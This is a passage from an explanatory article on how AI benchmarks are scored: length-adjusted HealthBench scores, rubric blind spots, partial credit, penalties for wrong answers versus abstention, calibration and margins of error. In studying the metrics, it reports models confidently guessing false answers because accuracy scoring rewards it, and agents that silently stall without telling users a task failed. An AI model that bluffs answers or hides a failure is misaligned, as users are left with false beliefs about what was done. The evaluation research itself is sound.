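In the invented rubric, a two-sentence reply scored 60%. A reply that covers everything a family might do about a suspected stroke would probably also mention the time of onset and food and drink, and so score 100%. Padding would not lower the score, because none of the negative criteria penalises it. A long answer may be better for the reader, but it also has more chances to meet a criterion by accident.

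OpenAI now publishes a second score that adjusts for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On the full HealthBench, the model loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above that and gains 2.99 for every 500 below. On HealthBench Hard, the rate is 3.92 points. OpenAI doesn't tell the models about the penalty. The figures in this table come from the GPT-6 card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

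| Model | Average length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest unadjusted score and the lowest adjusted one. KMed-31B, a medical model whose answers on HealthBench Hard averaged about 4,100 characters, had a similar drop in rank. Calculated from the figures in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), its unadjusted score was about 42, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 39 and Claude Opus 5 at 38. After the adjustment, it scored 25, below Claude Opus 5 at 32 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.

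The length adjustment is crude because it deducts as many points for 500 characters of useful advice as for 500 characters of padding. It also adds points to very short answers, so a blank reply would get almost 16 points on HealthBench Hard if the formula were applied literally. OpenAI publishes the unadjusted score, the adjusted score and the average length together, which lets readers see how much of a model's lead depends on length.

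Answer length may also affect comparisons with people. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher on HealthBench than physicians' replies. A busy doctor who writes three sentences will miss many criteria, even if those sentences are the right ones.

### HealthBench Professional

In 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which tests chatbots on the kinds of help clinicians ask for. It covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

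Scores on the new test are still rising. Adjusted for length, GPT-5 scores 46.2, GPT-5.5 scores 51.8, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60.5 and GPT-6 Astra scores 64.7. On the original HealthBench, the adjusted scores of the same four models all lie between 56.5 and 58.3. OpenAI recommends the new test for measuring progress and says that gains on it have been much better at predicting gains on the company's other internal tests. Outsiders can't check this because those tests are private.

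### Errors that a rubric doesn't mention

A rubric can deduct marks only for mistakes that someone anticipated. To find out how much this matters, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took o3's answers to medical questions from HealthBench and had another model insert one error into a copy of each, such as a wrong dose, a wrong diagnosis or a missed danger sign, leaving the rest unchanged. They then graded the original and the altered copy with the same rubric.

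Farrow and colleagues measured how often the original answer scored higher than the altered version, counting a tie as half. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect rubric would give 1. HealthBench got 0.599, and HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. The most common result was a tie. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no real difference to the score.

Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the pairs, and in about 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed most strongly about wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics detected least often.

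Rubrics were best at catching planted errors when a criterion named the exact fact that the error changed. HealthBench has more than 11 criteria per question in this sample and HealthBench Professional has about two, which probably explains part of the difference between them. HealthBench Professional may still be better at ranking models, as OpenAI says, but a high score on it is weak evidence that the answers contain no dangerous mistakes. The planted errors don't show how often models make such mistakes on their own.

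Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against web search results. On 380 pairs of answers that had tied on the rubric, this check flagged about 78% of the planted errors. But it also flagged something in 55% of the original answers, and nobody verified which of those flags were right. For now, a search check is more useful for choosing which answers a clinician should read than for deducting marks automatically.

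### One category, three scoring rules

AgentAbstain has 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair the agent should act, and in the other something is wrong and it should refuse or ask a question. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, with no partial credit for getting only one right.

Sometimes agents that should have declined did nothing harmful but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. These silent stalls made up 17.8% of the runs. Liu and colleagues counted them as failures, then recalculated the scores of all 17 models, giving stalls half credit and then full credit. This table shows four of the models.

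| Model | Silent stalls | No credit | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 59.4% | 67.0% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.9% | 59.1% | 61.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 52.6% | 59.0% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.6% | 33.5% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

Giving half credit barely changed the ranking, which had a rank correlation of 0.958 with the original (1 means an identical order). Giving full credit lowered the correlation to 0.809. Claude Opus 4.7, which rarely stalls silently, dropped from second place to fifth, while Kimi K2.5 gained 24 points and rose from sixteenth to thirteenth.

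A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee that a given pair of models will keep its order. Even with half credit, GPT-5.5 overtook Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had been slightly ahead. The correlation also stayed high partly because most of the models had similar shares of silent stalls. In the earlier example, models A and B had 20 and 4 partly correct replies, and half credit was enough to reverse their order.

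Liu and colleagues keep the strict rule because a silent stall gives the user nothing to act on. Someone who asked an agent to pay a bill may believe it has been paid. Still, an unpaid bill is usually easier to fix than a payment to the wrong account, so a company mainly worried about harmful actions could reasonably give silent stalls some credit, though it should also report them separately.

### When part of an answer is worth having

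Partial credit is more informative than strict marking when the user can see what is missing from an answer and supply it. For example, an engineer who reads "30 kN·m" with no location will notice the gap and ask again. Partial credit also helps when strict scores are too low to separate models.

Partial credit hides a failure when the user can't tell which part of a reply is wrong or missing. A medical reply that meets nine of ten criteria may score 90%, but if the tenth was the dose, the patient could be harmed. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) presents a test built around finished legal work, in which a task passes only if the work meets every criterion. Harvey sells AI tools to law firms. clawdbytes (2026) quotes the company's reasoning that a deal report identifying eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful", because a missed risk could change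 the economics of the deal.

Strict marking of long rubrics produces very low scores. One of Harvey's tasks has 57 criteria. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 57, and so pass the task, only about 5% of the time. In Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 7.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.8%. When Artificial Analysis launched its own version of the test, Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%.

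All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that a report meets, a flawless report on a 57-criterion task fails about 44% of the time. Harvey therefore has models from several families grade each run and averages the results. The current version from Artificial Analysis scores each task by the share of a panel of graders that passed every criterion, but gives zero if the work contains any material hallucination.

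The same kind of veto would suit a medical rubric. An answer that recommended a dangerous dose would score zero, however many other criteria it met, while an answer with harmless omissions would lose only the marks for those omissions. The tester can also publish both the strict score and the share of individual criteria met, as Vals AI does for the legal test. For short answers, publishing the numbers of correct, partly correct and wrong replies is enough, since readers can then decide how much credit to give a partly correct one.

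## Scoring wrong answers and "I don't know"

On the beam question, the wrong answer "45 kN·m, in the middle" and the reply "I don't know" both score zero under plain accuracy. An engineer would much rather get the second reply, because she can then look the answer up, whereas the wrong figure may end up in a drawing. A tester can reflect this preference in the score by penalizing wrong answers, but then has to decide how large the penalty should be and whether to tell the model about it.

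### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Under plain accuracy, "I don't know" always scores zero, so even a wild guess does better on average. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about three marks more than one that always abstains, but it would also state about 997 false birthdays.

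Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that if replies are marked only right or wrong, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They also examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, marks replies out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user but 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so it may also reward guessing. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring rules for part of the bluffing that users see.

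### From a penalty to a confidence threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 mark, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses L marks. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

marks from answering. This is more than zero when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L), which is the confidence threshold, t. To go the other way, from a threshold to a penalty, L = t ÷ (1 − t).

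| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected mark for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

An earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), pairs the 0.75 threshold with a penalty of 2. This is a slip, since the paper's formula gives a penalty of 3 for that threshold, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 0.67.

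A grader can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 mark for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. If t is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The two scales give different scores but always rank models in the same order.

The penalty, L, should reflect how much an error harms the user compared with how much a right answer helps. A chatbot that invents the load limit of a lift could kill someone, but little harm comes from inventing the meaning of an acronym. No single value of L suits a general-purpose chatbot, so testers should say what kind of use their chosen value represents.

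### The old correction for multiple choice

Some multiple-choice exams for people also penalise errors. The 2025 preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, as well as earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. The traditional correction sets the penalty so that blind guessing gains nothing on average. With k options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/k, so the penalty has to satisfy

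1/k − (k − 1)/k × L = 0, which gives L = 1/(k − 1).

Putting this into the threshold formula gives t = 1/k. With four options, the penalty is a third of a mark and the threshold is 25%.

The correction removes only the reward for blind guessing. A model that can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of being right, well above the threshold, and still gains a third of a mark per question on average by guessing.

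The correction for guessing has little effect on questions without options. If a question asks for a person's birthday, there are 365 possible answers, so the formula would set the penalty for a wrong one at 1/364 of a mark. That cancels the expected gain from a blind guess but ignores the harm a false birthday does. For open-answer questions, the tester has to base the penalty on the harm that errors cause.

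### SimpleQA and its F-score

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is the best-known question bank that marks abstentions separately. It has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), one person wrote each question, another answered it independently, and the question was kept only if their answers matched. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the bank is faulty, based on a third person's answers to 1,000 of the questions.

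A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that contradicts the answer key is incorrect even if it expresses doubt, so "I think it was van Dijk, but I'm not sure" counts as an error when Weghorst scored the goal.

Wei and colleagues combine the three marks into an F-score. This is the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of attempted questions. For c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n abstentions, the appendix to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* gives

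F = 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n).

An error adds twice as much to the bottom of the fraction as an abstention does, so the F-score penalises errors, but it still encourages a lot of guessing. Wei and colleagues warn that a model can always raise its F-score by answering when it is more than 50% sure, but the incentive starts much lower. Answering a question instead of abstaining adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction, and adds 2 to the top if the answer is right. The F-score therefore rises, on average, whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. This gives weak models the most encouragement to guess. A model with an F-score of 30% gains by giving any answer that it is more than 15% sure of, while one with an F-score of 80% gains only from answers that it is more than 40% sure of.

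Wei and colleagues recommend a fixed penalty for wrong answers as the version without a loophole, although they call the choice of its size somewhat arbitrary. In their results, a penalty can change which model ranks first. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and abstained on 1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and abstained on 35%. GPT-4o leads by 9 points on accuracy and by 3 on the F-score, but with a penalty of one point per wrong answer (L = 1), it trails Claude by 15 points (−23 to −7).

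### Two models scored four ways

OpenAI's account of hallucination includes SimpleQA results for two of its models. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The last column of this table shows a model that never answers.

| Scoring rule | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Constant abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
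| Accuracy | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| F-score | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| L = 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| L = 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy but lower under every other rule. The two would tie at a penalty of about 0.04 per wrong answer, so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who thinks 25 wrong answers do less harm than one right answer does good. With L = 3, both models score far lower than they would by answering "I don't know" to every question. With L = 1, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores only slightly lower than it would that way.

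o4-mini's higher accuracy doesn't show that it knew more. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA again and got accuracies of 16.0% and 20.6%. They then told both models to make their best guess and never abstain, and the order reversed, with 21.8% for GPT-5-mini and 20.2% for o4-mini. The newer model had scored lower on accuracy only because it had declined 63% of the questions.

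The rerun also shows that GPT-5-mini was mostly right to decline. When it had to guess, it answered an additional 62% or so of the bank's questions but gained under 6 points of accuracy, so only about one in ten of the extra answers was correct. Even a penalty of 0.2 per wrong answer would have made those guesses lower its score.

### SimpleQA Verified: one question bank, two policies

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, including nearly all of 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also balanced the topics and corrected some answers. These changes made the set easier, so the researchers restored the difficulty by dropping questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered correctly.

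They also changed how the grader treats hedging. Under the original instructions, a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one is incorrect. Under the new ones, it counts as not attempted, while a reply that eventually settles on one candidate is graded on that candidate. With a penalty of 3, the change would raise the score for an undecided reply from −3 to 0. A tester who penalises errors therefore needs to define abstention precisely.

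Google reports the F-score, and its choice affects the ranking of cautious models most. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and got 54% of those right. Among the 13 models tested, it comes ninth on accuracy and seventh on the F-score. The published percentages also allow other rules, and by those it would come fourth with L = 1 and first with L = 3. (Every model is below zero with L = 3, so first place there means that it did the least damage.)

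Epoch AI runs the same 1,000 questions but reports plain accuracy, which it considers easier to interpret. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, since August 2026 Epoch AI has ended the prompt by telling the model that "This is a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no penalty. Epoch AI chose the wording after trying nine versions on 12 models.

Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Haiku's accuracy could not have exceeded 18%, even if every answer it gave had been correct. With the new instruction, the retested models declined under 1% of questions on average, down from 15%, and Epoch AI withdrew the old scores.

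Both policies are reasonable, but they measure different things. Epoch AI's scores compare how many of these facts models can produce when they must attempt an answer. They don't show what a model does when it is unsure about a user's ordinary question. Google's figures are closer to measuring that behaviour, although the F-score combines it with knowledge and the two are hard to separate. A reader who sees two different SimpleQA Verified scores for one model should first check which policy each tester followed.

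### AA-Omniscience and the meaning of "hallucination rate"

The AA-Omniscience index applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and scores partly correct answers and abstentions as zero. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes it as wrong answers divided by total answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model didn't get right, so about 40% of its replies were wrong.

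The table converts some results into wrong replies per 100 questions. The first four rows are November 2025 launch results reported by Jackson and colleagues. The last row comes from the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and its hallucination rate follows from the row's other two figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
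| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | about −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 67 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has more than twice the hallucination rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku, yet it gave about half as many wrong answers. The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, which for Fable 5.2 were 21% of the total. As a model learns more, those questions become fewer and harder, and the rate can rise while the number of wrong answers falls. The rate is useful for judging what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, but a user who wants to know how often a reply will be false needs the number of wrong answers.

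A model can also keep its hallucination rate low by rarely answering, and one that never answers would have a rate of 0%. On an older version of the leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues, which already included models from autumn 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. It is a tiny model that is very unlikely to have known many of the answers.

Scores on the index have risen greatly since launch, when only three of 36 models scored above zero. On the older version of the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 43. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions in October 2026 and renamed the index Net Score. Most models' scores fell with the change, so Claude Fable 5.2's score of 67 understates the progress. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%.

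### Should silence score zero?

When the index launched, a model that declined every question would have placed fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation of the index, although even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could lower the penalty for a wrong answer to 0.5. Under that rule, Claude 4.1 Opus would have scored about 20, GPT-5 about 14 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 5, all higher than a model that declined every question.

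If a wrong answer harms a user as much as a right one helps, a model with an index of −10 leaves that user worse off on those questions than having no model would, so scoring it below a model that never answers is not in itself a flaw. A penalty of 0.5 is right for users who lose half as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. Choosing it just because the ranking looks more sensible would be a mistake.

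The index depends on how hard the questions are, and Artificial Analysis tested draft questions on leading models to make sure that the bank was hard. A model that gets 39% of such questions right may get 95% right on what its users ask, and would then score +90 with the same penalty for wrong answers, even if it never abstained. A negative index on a hard bank is evidence that a model should abstain more on hard questions, but not that users would be better off without it.

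A tester can prevent a model that answers few or no questions from ranking well by publishing accuracy next to the penalised score, or by requiring models to attempt a minimum share of the questions before ranking them.

### Telling the model the rule

A model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been given. The AA-Omniscience prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but not how much better. A cautious model may therefore score well because it accurately separates the questions it can answer from those it can't, or because its usual level of caution happens to suit the penalty.

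Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. For example, the prompt might state that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer and that the model should abstain if it is less than 75% likely to be right. Exams for people usually state their scoring rules too. One model can then be the best at every penalty, because it can guess freely when errors aren't penalized and abstain more when the penalty is high. If the rule is unstated, any level of caution suits only some penalties.

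They tried this on SimpleQA with four models, and compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. All figures here are marks per 100 questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 1, not stated, with check | L = 1, rule stated | L = 1, stated, with check |
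|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. But it removed far more wrong answers than right ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 wrong answers and 10 correct ones per 100 questions. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the check raised every model's score, whether or not the prompt stated the scoring rule.

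Stating the rule also helped without the check. Grok 4 rose from 2 to 22 points and GPT-5 from 5 to 18, while Gemini 3 Pro gained 3. When models used the check, stating the rule added only 2 to 5 points.

Kalai and colleagues also report that, when the scoring rules are stated, the method no longer lowers accuracy if wrong answers carry no penalty. But when the prompt forbade abstaining, they changed the method so that the model chose the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points therefore come from a second attempt at each question, not from abstaining at the right times.

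The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the check, which is lower than they would have scored by declining every question. They still gave too many wrong answers, even though they had been told that errors carried a heavy penalty.

### Does the model follow the threshold?

A model may abstain more after reading a scoring rule because it has compared its confidence with the rule's threshold, or just because the prompt mentioned abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated these two causes in small open models. Its main experiment used 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from four families at three stages of training each.

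Moon used a stated rule like that of Kalai and colleagues, and in some runs added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 0.75, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, whereas a model that followed the rule would abstain at least as often at the higher threshold.

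Without the extra line, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. On average, the models were inconsistent on 13.5% of the questions, for example declining a question at one threshold and then answering it at a stricter one. Other wording changes also had large effects. At the same threshold of 0.75, one paraphrase of the rule produced 35% abstention and another produced 10%. A line that permitted abstaining but gave no threshold produced 55%.

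Abstention barely rose with the threshold, partly because it had little room to rise: with the extra line, the models already abstained on 93% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5. A model that assigned nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right would show the same pattern, and would be following the rule. But four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points despite having plenty of room to rise.

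Moon also ran a test in which the model didn't have to estimate how likely its answer was to be correct. The prompt showed the model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but the threshold barely changed how often they abstained on real questions.

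These results don't contradict the four-model study, since its models were far more capable and mostly abstained more at higher thresholds. Moon's largest models had 32 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may behave differently. But the experiment shows that a high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is following a stated rule. A tester should run the question bank at two or more thresholds, keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged. A model that follows the rule should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises and rarely answer one that it declined at a lower threshold.

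The tester can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had the models answer everything, then asked each one separately whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "yes". Moon corrected those probabilities using questions with known answers, and the tester's program kept an answer only if its corrected probability exceeded the threshold. This kept 46% of the answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, so this time the threshold had a clear effect. At 0.5 the method also scored clearly higher than the "I abstain" line. It was less reliable on unfamiliar material, and when Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method scored worse than constant abstention at 0.75.

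### Measuring calibration

A threshold is useful only if the model's stated confidence reflects its accuracy, which calibration measures test. The usual method groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a model gives 90% confidence on 60 questions and gets 36 right, the gap for that group is 30 points. If it gives 50% confidence on another 40 and gets 20 right, the gap is zero. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 18 points. This weighted average is one common form of calibration error.

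That overconfidence lowers the score when wrong answers are penalized. With L = 3, the model would answer the 60 questions and score 36 − 3 × 24 = −36. If its confidence had matched its 60% accuracy, it would have abstained and scored 0.

Wei and colleagues measured calibration by asking models to state their confidence in each answer. Higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models consistently overstated it. They also asked each question 100 times and compared how often the most frequent answer appeared with how often it was right. For o1-preview, the two were roughly equal. This suggests that answer frequency can be a better measure of a model's confidence than its stated confidence, though it requires 100 times as many responses.

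A model can have a low calibration error and still make false statements. Kalai and colleagues, discussing the high calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it got every answer wrong and stated 0% confidence each time. A model that stated 0% confidence but got every answer right would have the worst possible calibration error.

Calibration error also doesn't show whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 30% of the time and always states 30% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Similarly, when Moon trained one small model to state better-calibrated confidence, two of the three trained versions gave 29% for about 99% of the answers. Their confidence was less inflated than before, but it no longer separated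 right answers from wrong ones well enough to set a useful threshold. A tester should therefore also report the model's accuracy on the answers it is most confident about, for example the top quarter.

### When plain accuracy is the better choice

Accuracy is easy to understand and can be calculated without deciding how heavily to penalise a wrong answer. If every model has to guess, it also compares knowledge more fairly than a score that depends on how readily each model declines to answer. Epoch AI's instruction and the rerun of GPT-5-mini both support this. Without an instruction to guess, accuracy penalises cautious models for declining to answer, which many users would want them to do.

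Some errors also do little harm. In their launch announcement, Jackson and colleagues note that an attempt that might fail can still be useful in other work, such as writing a new software feature. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it doesn't work. The same applies to any answer that takes seconds to check, such as the solution to an equation.

Error penalties also magnify faults in the answer key. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses one mark under plain accuracy, but 1 + L marks under a penalty of L. About 3% of the questions in SimpleQA are faulty, so a model that knew every answer would score 97% on accuracy but could fall to 70 with L = 9. On Humanity's Last Exam, experts disputed 15.4% of the answers. If all of those were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 85% on accuracy, 38 with L = 3 and −54 with L = 9, while a model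 that always said "I don't know" would score 0. A grader that rejects correct replies has the same effect. Large penalties are therefore suitable only when the key has very few errors and people have checked the grader carefully.

A tester who can run the question set twice can report two scores. In one run, the tester tells every model to guess and reports accuracy. In the other, the tester states a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt and reports the penalised score. If the tester also publishes how many replies were right, wrong or "I don't know", readers can rescore the second run with their own penalty. A hospital might subtract 9 points for each wrong answer, and the developer of a quiz app might subtract 0.1. The new scores won't show how the model would have behaved if the prompt had stated those penalties.

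## Running the test and stating the margin of error

Two testers who use the same question bank, answer key and scoring rule can still publish different scores for the same model. Their settings may differ, and even with identical settings, chance can move a score by several points.

### Settings that change a score

The settings that most often matter are the prompt wording, the reasoning effort, the maximum reply length, access to search and other tools, the interface the tester uses to reach the model, and the number of attempts.

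Prompt wording matters less than it once did on simple question sets. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs for running GPQA Diamond, each with its own prompt. Epoch AI also tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are). Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance on 198 questions.

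Cutting replies short can sharply lower a score. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that Soofi S, an open model for those two languages, first scored 9.8% on the Minerva-500 set of mathematics problems. The test program ended each reply at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which cut off many solutions before the final answer. After the developers removed the blank-line rule and raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the score was 79.4%. Before trusting a low score, a tester should check how many replies were cut off.

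When several companies host the same open model, the choice of host also affects the measured accuracy. Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty or shortened replies. On another host, gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because the setting never reached the model.

More reasoning and better tools both help a model score higher. Claude Fable 5.2 did better on Humanity's Last Exam at higher effort settings, and Grok 4 rose from 25.4% to 38.6% on the same exam when it could search the web, according to *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A tester should therefore list each combination of reasoning setting and tools as a separate entry.

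Most testers use the developer interface, or API, while most of the public uses a website or app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They asked each question five times, submitted both copies within seconds, and turned off memory and, where they could, web search. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API on average, and the ranking of the models could change. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Adding leaked copies of the websites' hidden instructions to the API prompts did not reliably close the gap. Some of it may come from different models, because the companies don't reveal which model version answers on the website. Whatever the cause, an employer whose staff will use the website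 should test the chatbot there.

### The margin around one score

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that.

| Score | Questions | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 2.1 points | ±4.2 points |
| 25% | 2,500 (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0.9 points | ±1.7 points |

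The second row matches the 25.32 ± 1.70 that Scale AI published for GPT-5. Halving a margin requires four times as many questions. The formula fails at the extremes. It gives a perfect score a margin of zero, but a model that gets all 198 questions right could still have a true error rate of about 1.5% (a quick upper limit is 3 divided by the number of questions).

For scores with partial credit or error penalties, the standard error is the standard deviation of the marks divided by √n. Penalties widen the margin of error because they spread the marks out. For the 100 replies in the first section's table, accuracy is 50% ± 10 points, while the score with one mark deducted per error is +25 ± 16.

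*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the margin of error by assuming that the questions are drawn at random from a much larger pool. If a tester drew many sets from that pool and calculated a margin around the model's score on each, the model's accuracy on the whole pool would fall within the margin for about 95% of the sets.

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are hand-picked sets of questions, not random samples. Their margin of error is a rough guide to how much the score would change if the same organisers collected another set in the same way. It doesn't cover the difference between these questions and the ones users ask, or errors in the answer key.

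Sometimes only accuracy on the exact questions in the set matters, as with a published driving-theory test or a list of open problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that the choice of questions then adds no uncertainty, so the margin needs to cover only the variation in the model's answers from one run to the next. This margin applies to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, and it is usually narrower than one that also covers the choice of questions.

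The formula also leaves out error from the grader. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) recalculated standard errors for two projects graded by language models, accounting for the choice of grader and the wording of its prompt. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the true margins were two to three times as wide. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between graders adds error that collecting more questions does not reduce. To reduce it, the tester has to average over several graders. Grader disagreement matters much more for long answers than for multiple choice, where graders have little to disagree about.

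### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 75% on the same 200 questions.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 140 | 20 |
| A wrong | 10 | 30 |

An unpaired comparison uses only the two totals. Their standard errors are 2.8 and 3.1 points, and the standard error of the gap is √(2.8² + 3.1²), or 4.2 points. This treats the models as if they had taken different tests, where one might have been lucky enough to get easier questions. But both models took the same questions, and on 170 of them they got the same result. A paired comparison takes the difference on each question first. If the models differ on a share d of the questions and the gap is g, the standard error of the gap is

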